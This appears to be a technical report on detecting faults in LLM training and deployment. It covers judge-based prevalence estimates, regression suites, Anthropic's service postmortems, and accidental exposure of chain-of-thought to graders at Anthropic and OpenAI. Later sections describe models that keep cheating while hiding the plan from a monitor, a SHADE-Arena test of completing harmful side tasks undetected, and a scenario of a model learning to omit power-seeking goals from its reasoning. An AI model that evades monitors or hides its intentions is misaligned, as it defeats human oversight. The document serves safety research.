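A judge's flag rate is a poor estimate of how common a fault is. In the example with a million rollouts, the judge flags 1.05 percent of them, but only 0.05 percent are faulty. If the team knows the judge's recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, it can estimate the true prevalence from the flagged share $q$:

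$$\hat p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

With $q = 0.01047$, $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, this gives the correct prevalence, 0.05 percent. But for rare faults the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.9 percent, the same $q$ gives a prevalence of 0.16 percent, three times as high. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 sound outputs.

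It is usually better to have people label a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones. The estimate is then

$$\hat p = q\,a + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $a$ is the share of labeled flags that are truly faulty and $b$ is the share of labeled unflagged outputs that are faulty. This doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's recall and false-alarm rate.

The method saves a lot of labeling when the behavior is common and the judge is good. Suppose a judge flags 20 percent of a checkpoint's outputs as flattering. People label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs, and find that 95 percent of the flagged ones and 1 percent of the unflagged ones are flattering. The corrected rate is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.01$, or 19.8 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Labeling 1,000 random outputs without a judge would give a margin of about 2.5 points. With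 a weaker judge, the gain nearly disappears. If people found flattery in only 70 percent of the flagged outputs and in 10 percent of the unflagged ones, the margin would be 2.3 points, compared with 2.6 for random labeling.

A judge makes it much easier to find an example of a rare fault, but not to prove that the fault is rare. Suppose people label 400 flags from the million rollouts and find 18 faulty ones, which implies that about 0.05 percent of all rollouts are both faulty and flagged. They also label 400 unflagged rollouts and find no faults. By the rule of three, up to 0.75 percent of the unflagged rollouts could still be faulty, about 16 times the rate found through flags. To show that the judge misses no more faults than it catches, they would have to read more than 6,000 unflagged rollouts.

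People should label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdict or explanation, just as they should compare checkpoints without seeing the rewards. Ideally, two people would label some of the same outputs.

When a team compares checkpoints, it should label new samples from each one, because the judge's accuracy can change with the model's style. Suppose the next checkpoint is warmer in tone, and the judge now flags 24 percent of its outputs as flattering, up from 20 percent. People agree with only 79 percent of these flags, because the judge often flags outputs that are merely friendly, and they again find flattery in 1 percent of the unflagged outputs. The corrected rate is 19.7 percent, almost the same as before.

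## Fixed behavioral tests run on every checkpoint

A behavioral regression suite gives every checkpoint the same prompts and compares the answers with behavior the developers wrote down in advance, whereas readers and LLM judges look at whatever outputs a run produces. A program can run the suite overnight without anyone reading the outputs. The weakness is that somebody first has to decide what to test.

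### What a test contains

A test needs prompts, an expected behavior, a scorer that decides whether an answer shows it, a number of answers to sample, and a threshold for raising an alarm. To catch the missing system prompts in SmolLM3, for example, a team could tell the model in the system prompt to answer only in French, then ask it 20 questions in English. A language-detection program would score the answers, and the alarm would go off if four or more weren't in French. A model that ignored system prompts would fail nearly all 20.

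A simple program is the best scorer where one will do, because it always scores the same answer the same way. Scoring flattery requires an LLM judge, and the team should keep that judge and its prompt fixed. If the team has to replace the judge, it should rescore saved answers from older checkpoints with the new one.

The idea comes from software engineering, where behavioral testing means checking what a program does without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it to language systems in a method called CheckList. The tester lists capabilities, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

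- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the city in an airline review, and expects the same result.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding an insult to a review, for instance, shouldn't make the model rate it as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no answer key, so they work even when the key is wrong. A model trained on a key without minus signs may answer 7 to both $10-3$ and $3-10$. A directional test would catch this by checking that the two answers have opposite signs.

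Simple tests can expose faults that a good accuracy score hides. One model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested correctly classified 91.5 percent of benchmark sentences with a negation, but failed on 84.8 percent of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends a frozen test suite that includes previously observed failures and is rerun whenever the model, its prompts or its source documents change. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, stores a digital fingerprint of the test set so that every version is tested on the same set. In a pilot with 81 comparisons between successive versions, it flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

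Newer models can lose a behavior completely. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave Anthropic's small Haiku models Python code with doctests, which are short tests written into the code's documentation. Haiku 3 kept all the doctests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A handful of prompts would have been enough to detect this.

### How many answers reveal a 3 percent drop

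Small drops take far more work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference $\delta$ in average score. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of answers per prompt. The variance $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two models differs from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to the same prompt vary. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for $\omega^2$ and 1/6 for the other two, a drop of 3 percentage points requires the following:

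| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Total answers from each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 |

Repeating each prompt lets the team write fewer prompts, but it increases the total number of answers. Even with unlimited repeats, the team would need about 970 prompts. Miller calculates that, for a suite of 198 prompts, collecting ten answers per prompt instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable drop from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

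These figures treat the prompts as a sample from all the prompts the team might have written. A team that only wants to know whether the model got worse on its own 200 prompts can leave out $\omega^2$. About 15 answers per prompt, or 3,000 in total, are then enough to detect a 3-point drop. But the drop may come from a few unusual prompts and be weak evidence of a decline in the model's general ability.

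Similar prompts, like rollouts from the same environment, add less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that the true margin of error on a reading test with several questions about each passage was three times what it would have been with unrelated questions. Using 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates could increase the margin of error in the same way.

The team should compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt. Suppose the pass rate on 1,000 prompts falls from 70 to 67 percent. If the team treats the two results as separate samples, the one-sided p-value is about 0.07, which is inconclusive. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, instead count only the prompts whose verdict changed. If $b$ prompts went from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, the p-value is

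$$\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)}.$$

When 65 results change from pass to fail and 35 from fail to pass, the pass rate still falls by 3 points, but the p-value is about 0.002. With some 20,000 prompts, Kübler and colleagues could detect a drop as small as 0.3 points.

Some verdicts change even when the model is the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran one Llama model twice with identical settings, 1.3 percent of the verdicts differed because of rounding errors. The team should therefore check whether more prompts got worse than better, instead of treating every changed verdict as a fault. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that, in a small manual check of Claude models, a database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but a single new failure could also be chance.

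In another of Kübler and colleagues' comparisons, a compressed version of a larger Llama model scored 17.7 percent on the fixed test, compared with 57.2 percent for the original. When they spot-checked the compressed model with different software, the drop was much smaller, which suggested a bug in the program they had first used to run it.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping prompts whose verdicts are unlikely to change, since they add cost but almost no information about a small general decline. A team looking for bugs should keep some of them, because if a new checkpoint repeatedly fails a prompt that every earlier checkpoint passed, something has probably broken.

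### False alarms in a suite of 200 tests

Suppose a suite has 200 independent tests, each with 20 answers, and a sound model's answers pass 95 percent of the time. The table compares several alarm rules. The last column gives the chance of an alarm on a test where a fault has cut the pass rate to 70 percent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Expected false alarms per checkpoint | Chance of at least one | Chance of catching the fault |
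|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures | 3.2 | 96% | 89% |
| 5 or more failures | 0.5 | 40% | 76% |
| 6 or more failures | 0.07 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 or more failures, and again in a rerun | 0.05 | 5% | 80% |

The rerun is the best choice here. It produces slightly fewer false alarms than the strict rule, catches many more real faults, and requires little extra testing because the team repeats only the flagged tests. Over 50 checkpoints, the team should still expect two or three false alarms.

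### What Anthropic's tests missed

Two accounts by Anthropic illustrate what such tests miss in practice. The faults they describe were in the software that serves Claude and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They were not objective bugs, because they did not arise in training, but they got past many of the checks that developers also use on checkpoints.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that went undetected by benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial deployments to small groups of users. In the first, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the second, a wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and caused obvious syntax errors in code. In the third, a compiler bug could discard the most likely next token.

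Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three product changes. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. It also told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more.

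| Fault | Start | Fix or reversal | Days | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Some requests to three models |
| Discarded tokens | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | 9–18 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
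| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Sessions idle for over an hour |
| Limit on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | Claude Code with three models |

The routing error was hard to detect partly because it affected few requests. Suppose Claude normally passes 90 percent of a suite's tests, but only 60 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the overall pass rate falls by 0.24 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. With 16 percent affected, it falls by 4.8 points. A suite that ran on separate test servers would have shown no drop. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer could still pass.

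An objective bug is easier to test for in this respect because it changes the model itself, so if a prompt in the suite triggers the fault, it will do so on any server.

The bug that deleted reasoning is a better example of a missing test. Several human and automated code reviews, various automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch it. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. After Anthropic began investigating, it took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

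The length limit passed weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation or say how many comparisons it made, so chance is hard to rule out. But the drop appeared in both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes a real effect more likely. By Miller's formula, a narrow suite of a few hundred prompts would probably have missed it.

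Anthropic's evaluations had shown that the reduced reasoning slightly lowered intelligence and made delays much shorter. Anthropic decided that the trade-off was worthwhile, but users disagreed. This wasn't really a failure of testing, because a test suite can measure such a trade-off but can't determine which side matters more.

### User reports as a detector

Users noticed problems in both periods before Anthropic had found the causes. They run far more varied prompts than any suite and don't need to be told what to look for. Anthropic credits the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with allowing it to find and fix the 2026 problems.

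But user reports are a noisy signal. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late August because it couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and normally gets 1,000 complaints, but users complain about 1 percent of misrouted requests. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, complaints rise to about 1,070, which could be an ordinary busy day. If 16 percent are misrouted, complaints rise to about 2,440. Anthropic writes that negative reports spiked on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but that it didn't immediately connect the two.

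The routing also made the reports contradictory. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some people had a bad experience while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic's privacy and security rules limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Training rollouts mostly don't have this problem, which is a good reason to look for faults before release.

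Some users took their own measurements. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had become quicker to edit files and did less research first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her report, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. InfoQ also quotes a user who warned that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in automated work. User reports may therefore become less effective at detecting problems as people leave more of their work to agents.

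### Faults that nobody thought of

The main objection to regression suites is that they catch only faults someone has thought of. OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update. The company also writes that the goblin habit, unlike many bugs, didn't show up as a sharp drop in an evaluation.

The usual reply is that people need to discover each bug only once, because the team then adds a permanent test for it, as OpenAI did for sycophancy and Anthropic did for unexpected characters.

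A good test includes the original prompt and variants with different wording and topics. The team should run it on both the faulty checkpoint and the repaired one. If the faulty checkpoint passes, the test doesn't detect the bug. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic similarly developed evaluations that could better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

Old bugs are worth testing for because they can return. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed the compiler bug. A permanent test for dropped tokens might have caught the bug, but only if the test covered many configurations, because the bug appeared only with some batch sizes.

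Tests built from known bugs can still miss others. Ribeiro and colleagues worked with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment model. The team had already gone through many rounds of fixing bugs and adding examples of them to its benchmarks. In a session of about five hours, it came up with roughly 30 new tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

This supports the objection, since years of accumulated tests had missed those bugs. But it also suggests people can think of many more faults when they work through a list of capabilities. In a separate experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 significant bugs, those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The groups had only six people each, but the difference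 is large.

### General tests for unforeseen faults

A test can catch a bug that nobody predicted. Teams can measure the length, language, repetition and refusal rate of answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts. A measure of sexual content, for instance, would have caught the GPT-2 sign error. Anthropic's new tests for unexpected characters should also catch other bugs that corrupt text.

Such measurements have no correct value, so the team has to compare them with earlier checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless questions and a later one refuses 50. The formula for comparing word counts gives a $z$ of about 3.6, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. The cause may be a new safety policy or a broken grader, and someone has to read some of the refusals to find out which.

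General tests still miss faults that barely affect what they measure, such as the goblins or the missing minus signs. Tests on whole distributions detect more kinds of change, but they also flag most harmless updates.

### Suites that go stale or leak

A suite becomes less useful as models improve. If every checkpoint passes every test for a year, the team learns only that a few old bugs haven't returned, and it needs harder or different tests. Tests also become outdated when developers change how they want the model to behave. If they decide that answers should be shorter, a test that requires a full explanation will fail even though the model is behaving as intended. Someone has to review each of these failures, because a team that updates expected answers automatically will eventually record a buggy output as the correct one.

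Running every test on every checkpoint can also get expensive. *CASPER* (2026) groups related tests and uses logs of an agent's behavior to predict which groups a change is most likely to affect, so a team with a limited budget can run those first. This makes sense for a change with known effects, but an objective bug often affects behavior that nobody expected to change, so the team should still run a few tests from every group.

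A leak of test prompts into the training data is more dangerous, because it makes a faulty model look healthy. This can happen when a team publishes the prompts, reuses rollouts that contain them, or trains on examples it wrote to fix a failed test. The model may then learn the expected answers without learning the behavior. *Evaluation Blindness* lists such contamination as one way benchmark scores can stay good while training damages a model.

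The team can check for a leak by writing new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. If a checkpoint passes 98 percent of 200 old prompts but only 81 percent of 200 new ones, it has probably learned the old ones. A fingerprint like Alteron's can't reveal a leak, because it shows only that nobody has changed the test set.

Choosing checkpoints by their suite scores can cause a milder version of the same problem, even if no prompt leaks. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down by about 2 points. The best score will be nearly 4 points too high on average, which is enough to hide a 3-point drop. The team should therefore keep some tests out of both training and checkpoint selection, and run them only on the chosen checkpoint.

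## Bugs that leave no visible mark in the outputs

Readers, LLM judges and regression suites all check what a model writes. They can miss a bug in what the grader receives, because it may leave the model's text unchanged or even make it look better. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed a bug of this kind, in which graders had seen the chain of thought of models in training. Both companies try to prevent this.

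### Why developers hide the reasoning from graders

When Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged, their model often kept cheating without writing down its plan. A grader that sees the chain of thought can have the same effect, even if nobody intended it as a monitor. If a model writes that it will hard-code an answer, the grader will probably give it a low score, and the model can score higher by leaving out the remark.

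Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the ability to detect bad intentions in a model's reasoning may be fragile. They recommend that developers consider how development decisions affect that ability.

Exposing a model's reasoning to the grader by mistake is an objective bug. The code that prepares the grader's input might pass on the whole rollout instead of only the answer, and a developer who saw that line would correct it at once. The earlier case of Claude Opus 4 is less clearly a bug. Redwood Research writes that oversight of that model also covered its reasoning, but apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

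The bug has no effect if the reasoning doesn't change the grader's scores. If it does, someone reading the reasoning will find fewer plans to cheat, which looks like an improvement.

People have trouble noticing when something stops appearing in a model's outputs. Suppose an earlier checkpoint mentions a certain bad intention in one rollout in 1,000, and a later checkpoint never does. By the formula for comparing two rates, a team needs about 7,800 rollouts from each checkpoint for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, and it also has to know which intention to count.

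Redwood Research expects such training mainly to make a model less likely to write down thoughts when it doesn't need to. The working steps of a hard calculation would therefore remain, but a remark about why the model is taking a shortcut could disappear. The reasoning would still look detailed and useful, but it would lack the part a monitor most needs.

### The errors at Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a technical error had made the reward signal depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately from late in training. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

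In April, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8 percent of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the model's reasoning. In some cases this code included preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. All the affected episodes involved computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering environments. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for those models.

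The February figure therefore covered only part of the exposure in Opus 4.6. Redwood Research argues that after noticing the smaller error, Anthropic should have changed its development process to prevent another one.

Anthropic's descriptions of the two errors don't explain how it found them. Someone reading training transcripts would have had little chance of noticing them, because a transcript shows what the model wrote, not what the grader received. Anthropic's automated review of Mythos Preview's training covered several hundred thousand transcripts. If it covered a representative sample of 300,000, about 24,000 of those came from affected episodes, and they may all have looked normal.

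Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. It uses SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

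The side task had already appeared less often in Opus 4.6's reasoning, 26 percent of the time compared with 74 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggested two possible causes. It had trained the model on reasoning written by earlier models, and the model sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers, where graders are supposed to look. The larger exposure error, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed, is a third possible cause, and the test results can't separate the effects of the three.

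Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning by training one copy of the base model on reasoning from 11,000 math transcripts and another on paraphrases of that reasoning. The two did about equally well on competition problems, so the exact wording probably contained no hidden message that helped with mathematics. But the test can't detect omissions, because paraphrasing doesn't add back what the model left out.

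### Reading what the grader reads

Redwood Research argues that someone could probably have caught the 8 percent error by reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model. The calculation supports this. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none of them is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.00024,$$

or about 0.02 percent. The smaller error is a different matter. At a prevalence of 0.01 percent, the chance of finding at least one affected episode is

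$$1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1 percent. Since Anthropic gives 0.01 percent as an upper limit, the true chance was even lower. Redwood Research acknowledges that an audit would have been much less likely to catch this error.

The argument also requires that the reader knows the reasoning shouldn't be there. A chain of thought in the grader's input is fluent and relevant, so it doesn't look like a fault, and a reader without clear instructions might see eight examples and approve them all. If there is a one-in-four chance that nobody tells the reader to flag it, the audit will fail about a quarter of the time, however many samples the reader opens.

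Redwood Research suspects that poor communication may have contributed to the error. In its account, which it calls wild speculation, many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all for exposed reasoning. Anthropic's descriptions of the errors neither confirm nor contradict this.

How the reader draws the sample also matters. Redwood Research writes that 8 percent of environments were faulty, but Anthropic's figure refers to episodes. If 8 percent of environments were faulty and the reader opened ten inputs from each of ten random environments, the chance of missing the error would be $0.92^{10}$, or 43 percent. Sampling episodes at random from the whole run is a much better way to catch an error this common.

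Sampling by type of task would have worked better for the smaller error, because all the affected episodes involved one kind of request. If the error affected most requests of that kind, a few grader inputs from each type of task would have been enough to reveal it. Concentrating some audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end, as Redwood Research suggests, would have helped less. Even if all the affected episodes fell in the last tenth of the run, 100 random inputs from that tenth would have had at most a 10 percent chance of including one.

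Reading 100 inputs at two minutes each takes a little over three hours. This is consistent with an outside estimate by Redwood Research that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. Redwood Research also estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It acknowledges that the audit is harder before the first large run, when a team may not yet have a representative sample of its environments. But an audit of the Opus 4.6 run might still have protected Mythos Preview.

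The table shows what a person might see, depending on what they open.

| Material | Possible sign of exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Final answers | None |
| Full rollouts | Fewer admissions of cheating, which looks like progress |
| Rollouts with their rewards | Low rewards for good answers with frank reasoning |
| Exact grader input | Reasoning where only the answer should be |
| Code that prepares the grader's input | An instruction to pass on the whole rollout |

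The choice of what to read can therefore matter as much as the reader's expertise. An expert could read thousands of rollouts without finding this bug, while a new employee given 100 grader inputs and one clear instruction would almost certainly find it.

Reading the grader's input can expose other bugs. If an answer key has lost its minus signs, the input may show the model's answer of −7 next to a reference answer of 7. If one problem in 50 has a negative answer, a random sample of 100 inputs has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of those problems, though the model's answer may be wrong and match the faulty key.

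### Changing the reasoning and scoring again

Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test. A program takes a finished rollout, changes only the reasoning, and runs the grader on both versions. If the grader doesn't receive the reasoning, its two inputs are identical. With a deterministic grader, any difference in score therefore means the reasoning has leaked into its input.

An LLM grader may score the same text differently each time, so the program has to compare averages over many pairs. Suppose repeated scores for one rollout have a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given average shift at the 5 percent level, the program needs the following:

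| Average shift in score | Pairs of scores needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 63 |
| 0.04 points | 9,800 |
| 0.01 points | 156,800 |

A team can make the shift larger by choosing the new reasoning well. A harmless paraphrase might not affect the score even if the grader sees it, but a statement that the model is about to cheat probably would.

The team should also test each environment separately. If the altered reasoning lowers the score by 0.5 points in 8 percent of rollouts and has no effect in the rest, the average shift is 0.04 points. The team would then need 9,800 pairs from the whole run to detect a leak that it could detect with 63 pairs from an affected environment.

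A simpler check is to put a random string in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input. This finds a leak even when the leaked reasoning doesn't change the grader's score. The change in score from the other check is still needed to tell whether training rewards changes to the reasoning.

Both checks miss reasoning that the model writes in its answer, because the grader is supposed to see the answer. Ryan, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that showing this reasoning to the grader puts more pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models than the accidental errors did.

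In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that LLM graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found these errors by building an automated system to detect training on the chain of thought and applying it to past runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

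For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the rollouts, but Redwood Research could not tell whether that meant 1.5 percent of all the model's reinforcement learning or only of the affected part. If it meant all the reinforcement learning, a random sample of 100 grader inputs would have had about a 78 percent chance of including an exposed one.

This is a clear case of a program finding an objective bug that people had overlooked. But it did so only after the runs had finished, so as a defense it will be mainly useful for checking future runs before or during training.

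### How much harm the exposure did

On the Alignment Forum, a commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that the 8 percent error probably had no effect, because a grader could check the results of the affected tasks and the model's reasoning therefore wouldn't matter. Someone disagreed in a reply, arguing that a reward model may also check whether the model followed general rules of conduct, and could naturally penalize a stated plan to cheat.

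The reply is more persuasive for the episodes that used preference models. The reasoning doesn't affect the score from a program that only compares a number with an answer key, but it may well affect the score from a model that judges overall quality. Outsiders can't tell how much pressure the error created without knowing how many of the affected episodes used each kind of grader.

OpenAI published more evidence, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with its conclusion that substantial harm is unlikely. OpenAI found that graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access to the reasoning agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.

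OpenAI also tracked a score for how well a monitor could understand the models from their reasoning, and it stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it trained models with varying amounts of pressure on their reasoning and found no change in several properties of the text. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

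Redwood Research calls the results moderately strong evidence against serious damage. The results removed about 80 percent of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Redwood's remaining concern is that all these measurements could miss a small or rare effect.

For instance, two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3 percent of the time even if neither sees the reasoning. The comparison would then be too imprecise to rule out another 1 percent of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

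A rare effect could be even harder to see. In one of Redwood Research's scenarios, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. That is 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent, or 0.0015 percent of all rollouts. (Redwood Research's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.)

If each of those rollouts loses half a point, the average reward in the affected rollouts falls by only 0.0005 points. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best possible model implies that the odds of mentioning the goal fall by a factor of about 148 in the affected environments. The drop would be smaller in a real run, but the model might still learn to leave the goal out. The rest of its reasoning would be unchanged, so the monitoring score could stay the same.

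A frontier training run is so large that even a tiny share of it may matter. Redwood Research guesses that this one may have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the scenario covers about 150 million. In another scenario, the reasoning changes the score in 1 percent of affected rollouts, which would be about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research thinks that could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of the problem has used. Outsiders can't check the actual amount because it is commercially sensitive.

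OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood Research also considers it unlikely. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the exposure suppressed mentions of such goals or of other worrying things. Even if it did, Redwood Research expects the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

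The perturbation test could address part of this disagreement. A team could insert statements about gaining power into a few hundred rollouts and have the affected grader score each rollout with and without them. About 63 pairs would be enough to detect a half-point penalty, even if it didn't show in the average over ordinary rollouts. The test would show whether the grader penalized such statements, but not whether the model had ever made any or had learned to omit them.

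Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's post, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. Some of the post's claims still rest on evidence that OpenAI hasn't shared. Redwood writes that the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting evidence in its favor.

### Other reasons for less revealing reasoning

Exposure to a grader is only one possible cause when a model's reasoning becomes less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several others, including deliberate training against a monitor and reasoning that takes place inside the network instead of in text. Pressure on the answers can also affect the reasoning, since the same model writes both.

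Another measure, controllability, is how well a model can change its reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. This is only somewhat reassuring for a model affected by OpenAI's error, because a model that fails to avoid a word on request could still have learned in training not to mention a certain kind of goal.

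Controllability has since risen sharply. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports rates of 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra on shorter chains of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. But the earlier study that The Decoder describes found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effect probably depends on the kind of training, so a change in this measure is weak evidence of a leak. Rerunning the training without the exposure is a much better test, but it is very expensive for a large model.

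Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitoring in all three of the deliberately damaged models tested, including one whose reasoning had been trained to evade a monitor. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, so it avoids repeating the original mistake. But if a rarely mentioned goal hardly affects the output, mentioning it would add little information about the output, so this reward might not bring such mentions back.

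## When to check a long run and who can stop it

A bug wastes compute until someone stops the run. How long that takes depends on how often the team checks, how likely each check is to catch the bug, and how quickly someone with the authority to stop the run does so.

### The expected delay

Suppose a team checks a run every $T$ hours and a bug starts at a random moment. The next check comes $T/2$ hours later on average. If each check catches the bug with probability $d$, an average of $(1-d)/d$ checks will miss it first, and each miss adds another $T$ hours. The expected delay is therefore

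$$\frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-d}{d}.$$

The table applies this to an invented 30-day run on 1,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each, or $2,000 an hour in total. One bug occurs during the run, and each check has a 50 percent chance of catching it. A check takes two hours of reading at $100 an hour.

| Time between checks | Expected delay | Compute wasted | Cost of a month's checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
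| 24 hours | 36 hours | $72,000 | $6,000 | $78,000 |
| 6 hours | 9 hours | $18,000 | $24,000 | $42,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.5 hours | $3,000 | $144,000 | $147,000 |

In this example, checking about every seven hours costs the least. For a run ten times as large, the best interval would be a little over two hours, because wasted compute costs more while reading costs the same.

Checking every six hours instead of daily takes four times as much reading in this example if each check stays the same size. Splitting the same amount of reading into four smaller checks barely shortens the delay when few outputs show the fault. If a batch of 60 random outputs has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, a batch of 15 has only a 16 percent chance, and the expected delay is about 35 hours with six-hourly checks, compared with 36 hours with daily ones. If nearly every output shows the fault, 15 outputs reveal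 it about as reliably as 60, and the expected delay falls from 12 hours to 3.

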